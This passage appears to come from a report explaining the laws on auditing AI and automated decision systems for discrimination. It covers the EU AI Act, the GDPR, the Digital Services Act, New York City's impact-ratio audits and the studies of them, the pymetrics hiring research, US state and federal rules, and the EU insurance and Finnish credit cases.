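| EU AI Act | Developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Examine the data for bias | Most high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
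| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to be high-risk | Impact assessment before starting | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million EU users | Yearly risk assessment and independent audit | In force |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools | Yearly comparison by sex and race | In force |
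| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employers | None, but it bans discriminatory use of AI | In force |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Companies that use software for important decisions | None, but it requires notices and records | Starts on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| California privacy rules | Larger businesses that automate significant decisions | Written risk assessment | In force, with later deadlines for existing systems |

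Only New York City's law prescribes a numerical comparison between groups.

British public bodies come closest to having a general duty to audit. The Equality Act 2010 requires them to consider how their policies affect different groups. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using face-recognition software without taking reasonable steps to check it for racial or gender bias. Most private companies have no such duty. An equality body can still find that ordinary discrimination law requires a company to monitor its system, as the Dutch institute did in the Meta case, but usually only after someone complains.

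### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest duties to a list of *high-risk* uses. The list includes targeting job adverts, scoring people for credit, deciding who qualifies for welfare and prioritising emergency calls. It also covers software that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. This could include a ride dispatcher like DiDi's if a company used it in Europe. Choosing a chatbot model, recommending films and ordering a bank's telephone queue are not on the list.

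The developer of a high-risk system must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The developer must also document how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant to serve. But the Act doesn't prescribe a fairness measure or a maximum gap, so a developer could report equal hit rates for women and men and leave out error rates that differ. The Act also doesn't require the developer to compare each group's results with and without a profile field.

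A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that *profile* people, meaning systems that automatically use personal data to evaluate things like people's work, finances, health, interests or movements. A tool that ranks loan applicants by age and occupation therefore remains high-risk even if a bank employee makes the final decision.

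Some organisations that use high-risk systems also have to write a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first use. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They have to describe which groups the system could affect, how it might harm them and how staff will supervise it, but they don't have to measure anything.

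The duties were to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and credit assessment. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. The EU blamed the delay partly on late technical standards.

Systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A bank that launches a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and never redesigns it could avoid these duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

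### Data protection and platform rules

In 2018, Zuiderveen Borgesius called discrimination law and data protection law the most relevant legal tools against discrimination by AI. This remains largely true while the AI Act's main duties are on hold.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Such uses include extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Discrimination is one of the risks to consider, but the GDPR sets no method for measuring it. Organisations don't normally have to publish the assessment.

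The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. The restriction covers an automatic loan refusal, but usually not the choice of a film or chatbot model for a user. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that even calculating a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Human involvement can take a system outside the restriction, as in the Austrian court's AMAS ruling.

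The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a pre-use audit of large consumer platforms. At least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact, these platforms must assess whether their design and algorithms create systemic risks, including discrimination. An independent auditor checks each year whether they have met their obligations. But the platforms choose how to measure discrimination, so an audit doesn't necessarily compare recommendations for women and men.

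The same law also bars platforms from targeting adverts using profiles based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, and from showing profile-based adverts to users they know to be minors. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. None of these rules stops a platform from recommending content to adults by gender, age, occupation or location.

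An auditor could also use the version without profiling as a baseline, because the platform has already built it. But the users who choose it may differ from everyone else, so the platform should assign a sample of users to each version at random.

### Collecting data for an audit

The GDPR gives extra protection to *special categories* of data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender, age, occupation and location are ordinary personal data. A company still needs a legal basis and a clear purpose to use them as audit labels, but it doesn't need one of the narrow exceptions that permit the use of ethnicity data.

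A European company can therefore compare women with men much more easily than it can compare ethnic groups. This is a particular problem for audits of postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

Ordinary data can count as sensitive if they reveal a special category. In a 2022 case, the Court of Justice treated the name of a person's partner as sensitive because it could reveal the person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, an auditor who infers ethnicity from surnames and addresses is probably handling sensitive data.

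The original AI Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use special categories to find and correct bias. Since 27 July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. The EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the permission narrow, according to the National Law Review. It applies only when the data are strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet several conditions:

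- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation protects them with strong security.
- The organisation doesn't pass the data to anyone else or give others access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed them.

The ban on sharing makes it difficult to hand ethnicity records to an outside auditor. The auditor may have to send code to the company and receive only group totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. The deletion rule makes it harder to repeat an audit, so a company should save each group's totals before deleting the individual records.

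### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144 applies to tools that screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. Enforcement began in July 2023. The central measure is the *impact ratio*:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

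If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. US regulators have long used the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination.

The table shows part of a worked example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The ratio for women compares them with men, and the ratios for the combined groups compare them with White men.

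| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The only group in this table with a ratio below 0.80 consists of 17 women. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. Black men pass the four-fifths rule even though their selection rate is ten percentage points lower than White men's. That gap is less likely to be due to chance because it involves far more people. Auditors should therefore report confidence intervals with the ratios, although the city doesn't require them to.

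Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which in this example means fewer than 52 people. They must still publish that group's number of applicants and selection rate.

For tools that give each applicant a score, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the highest scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

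### What the New York audits leave out

The required audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age, disability, occupation or location. An employer could therefore publish an audit that shows no disparities for a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 50.

The law also doesn't cover some of the earliest hiring decisions. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers don't need an audit for software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. People who never hear about a job because of such software don't count as rejected applicants.

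An employer can keep using a tool with a low ratio, because Local Law 144 requires an audit but no particular response to it. Discrimination laws still apply, and a published gap could help an applicant bring a claim.

The city doesn't let auditors infer missing demographic data, for example from names. This avoids the errors of methods like BISG but can leave many applicants out of the calculation. Suppose an employer selects 50 percent of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. If another 50 applicants who didn't state their sex were all women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27, depending on how many of them were selected.

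In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) made this calculation for the audits they could find. Of these, 83 percent lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In the worst case, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, 28 percent could have been. The worst case is unlikely, but even the milder assumption leaves considerable doubt about audits that appear to pass.

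### Whether employers comply

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found 116, published by 31 organisations between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 percent of those companies used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

The other companies may not have broken the law, because a tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. A missing audit could therefore mean either that an employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses its title as the term for this uncertainty.

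The same freedom makes the published audits a poor guide to hiring tools in general, since an employer with bad results has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered. In the 13 audit reports examined in *Null Compliance*, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of audits included at least one ratio below 0.80. Both findings can be true because each audit reports many ratios. If each ratio independently had a 4 percent chance of being below 0.80, 56 percent of audits with 20 ratios would include at least one.

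Some audits could not show how a tool treated real applicants. When an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no standard for that data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

City officials also missed problems in the audits they checked. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of them never reached the responsible department. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling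 of complaints.

It is unclear whether the law has made hiring fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for both 2023 and 2024 in 13 cases, but often couldn't tell whether the employer had changed the tool between audits. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need comparable records from before and after it took effect, including from employers that published no audits.

### Hiring software that passes overall but fails for particular jobs

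The best evidence that an audit can miss discrimination comes from a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

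The researchers first calculated impact ratios for all applications together, then for each position. They counted a position as having *adverse impact* if a group's ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share recommended (White applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
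| Overall impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if these positions had matched the rate of the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Both groups pass the four-fifths rule overall, yet about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that fail it. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana says the pattern is roughly like a model favouring a group for warehouse jobs and disadvantaging it for finance jobs. For example, suppose the software recommends 60 percent of White and 40 percent of Black applicants for a finance job, and the reverse for a warehouse job, and each group has as many applicants for one job as for the other. Both groups then have an overall rate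 of 50 percent and the overall ratio is 1.00, but the ratio for each job is 0.67, which fails the rule.

Grouping positions by occupation usually hid the problem too. The combined ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.80 only in architecture and engineering.

New York City lets an employer rely on an audit that combines several companies' records, even if they hired for different types of jobs. The employer must either contribute its own records or be using the tool for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a separate calculation for each position. A company auditing a router could likewise compare groups within each type of request as well as overall.

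The games didn't ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. This didn't always work, possibly because the people who applied for a job differed from those in the data the company had used to check the model.

Only about 40 percent of applicants in the study stated their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 had done so. The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, and it measures recommendations rather than job offers. The researchers also couldn't tell how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs. They can therefore show that a pooled audit hides gaps, but not that each gap was illegal.

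### Illinois, Colorado and California

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has banned discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for those decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The amendment also prohibits using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics, but it doesn't require employers to test whether a postcode, or any other input, acts as a proxy.

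Colorado nearly imposed a much broader duty. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination and carry out impact assessments for high-risk systems. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the requirement to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

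Colorado's narrower replacement statute keeps requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights when software materially influences an important decision. A lawsuit by xAI could delay its start date of 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A separate 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to check that outside data and algorithms don't lead to unfair discrimination.

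California encourages employers to test their tools for bias but does not prescribe an audit. Under employment rules in force since October 2025, the quality and results of an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of any testing, can count as evidence in a discrimination case. The state's privacy rules require larger businesses to assess the risks before they use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. For systems already in use, the assessment is due by the end of 2027.

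### The federal retreat

Federal agencies in the United States have largely stopped pursuing cases of disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them, in Executive Order 14281, to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then decided to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

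These changes make a federal investigation less likely, but they don't repeal the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue. In one case, Derek Mobley alleges that software from Workday, a large provider of personnel systems, screened him out because of his race, age and disability. Dunham reports that the judge has allowed Workday to be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. New York City's audits would not have tested the software for bias by age or disability.

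### What voluntary standards add

Voluntary standards can fill some of the gaps between these laws. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and document the results. It can apply to any AI system, including a chatbot router or a call-centre queue. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, an outside body can certify that a company has a process for managing AI risks. Neither standard sets a maximum gap between groups, so a certified company could still serve some groups worse than others.

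European standards will carry more legal weight, because if a developer follows an official standard under the AI Act, its system will be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

### Why a field can pass an audit and still be unlawful

Using a profile field may be illegal even if an audit shows that it makes predictions more accurate for every group. For example, a 2004 EU directive generally banned insurers from charging women and men different premiums, but let countries make an exception if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception. In 2011, the Court of Justice ruled that an exception with no time limit conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment, and declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

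Suppose claims average €400 a year for women and €600 for men. An insurer that ignores gender predicts €500 for everyone and is wrong by €100 on average for each group. If it uses gender, it gets both averages right. Gender meets both fair use conditions, but EU law bars the insurer from charging men more on that basis.

The ruling still allows some inputs that correlate with gender. In later guidance, the European Commission said insurers could still set prices by the size of a car's engine, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. It also said insurers could keep collecting gender data for some internal purposes, such as calculating reserves, even though they can't use it in prices.

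A Finnish case applied similar reasoning to credit and several profile fields. The lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit to buy building materials online because of a score based on his gender, age, first language and place of residence. It hadn't looked at his income or finances, and he had no record of missed payments. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers scored lower than Swedish speakers.

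In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that the lender's practice was discriminatory and prohibited it, with a conditional fine of €100,000. The lender's statistics may well have been accurate for the groups, but they could not replace evidence about the applicant. The decision also shows that using location directly can be risky, even though it isn't on the usual list of protected characteristics.

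EU law prohibits age discrimination at work, with some exceptions, but has no similarly general ban for goods and services, so the rules there often depend on national law. In the United States, lenders may use age in a statistically sound credit-scoring system as long as it doesn't count against older applicants.

The law can also rule out a way of correcting a disparity found in an audit. US employment law forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex in hiring tests. An employer that finds its test rejects too many women can't lower the passing score for women alone. It has to change the test, its inputs or the cut-off for everyone, then measure the results for each group again.
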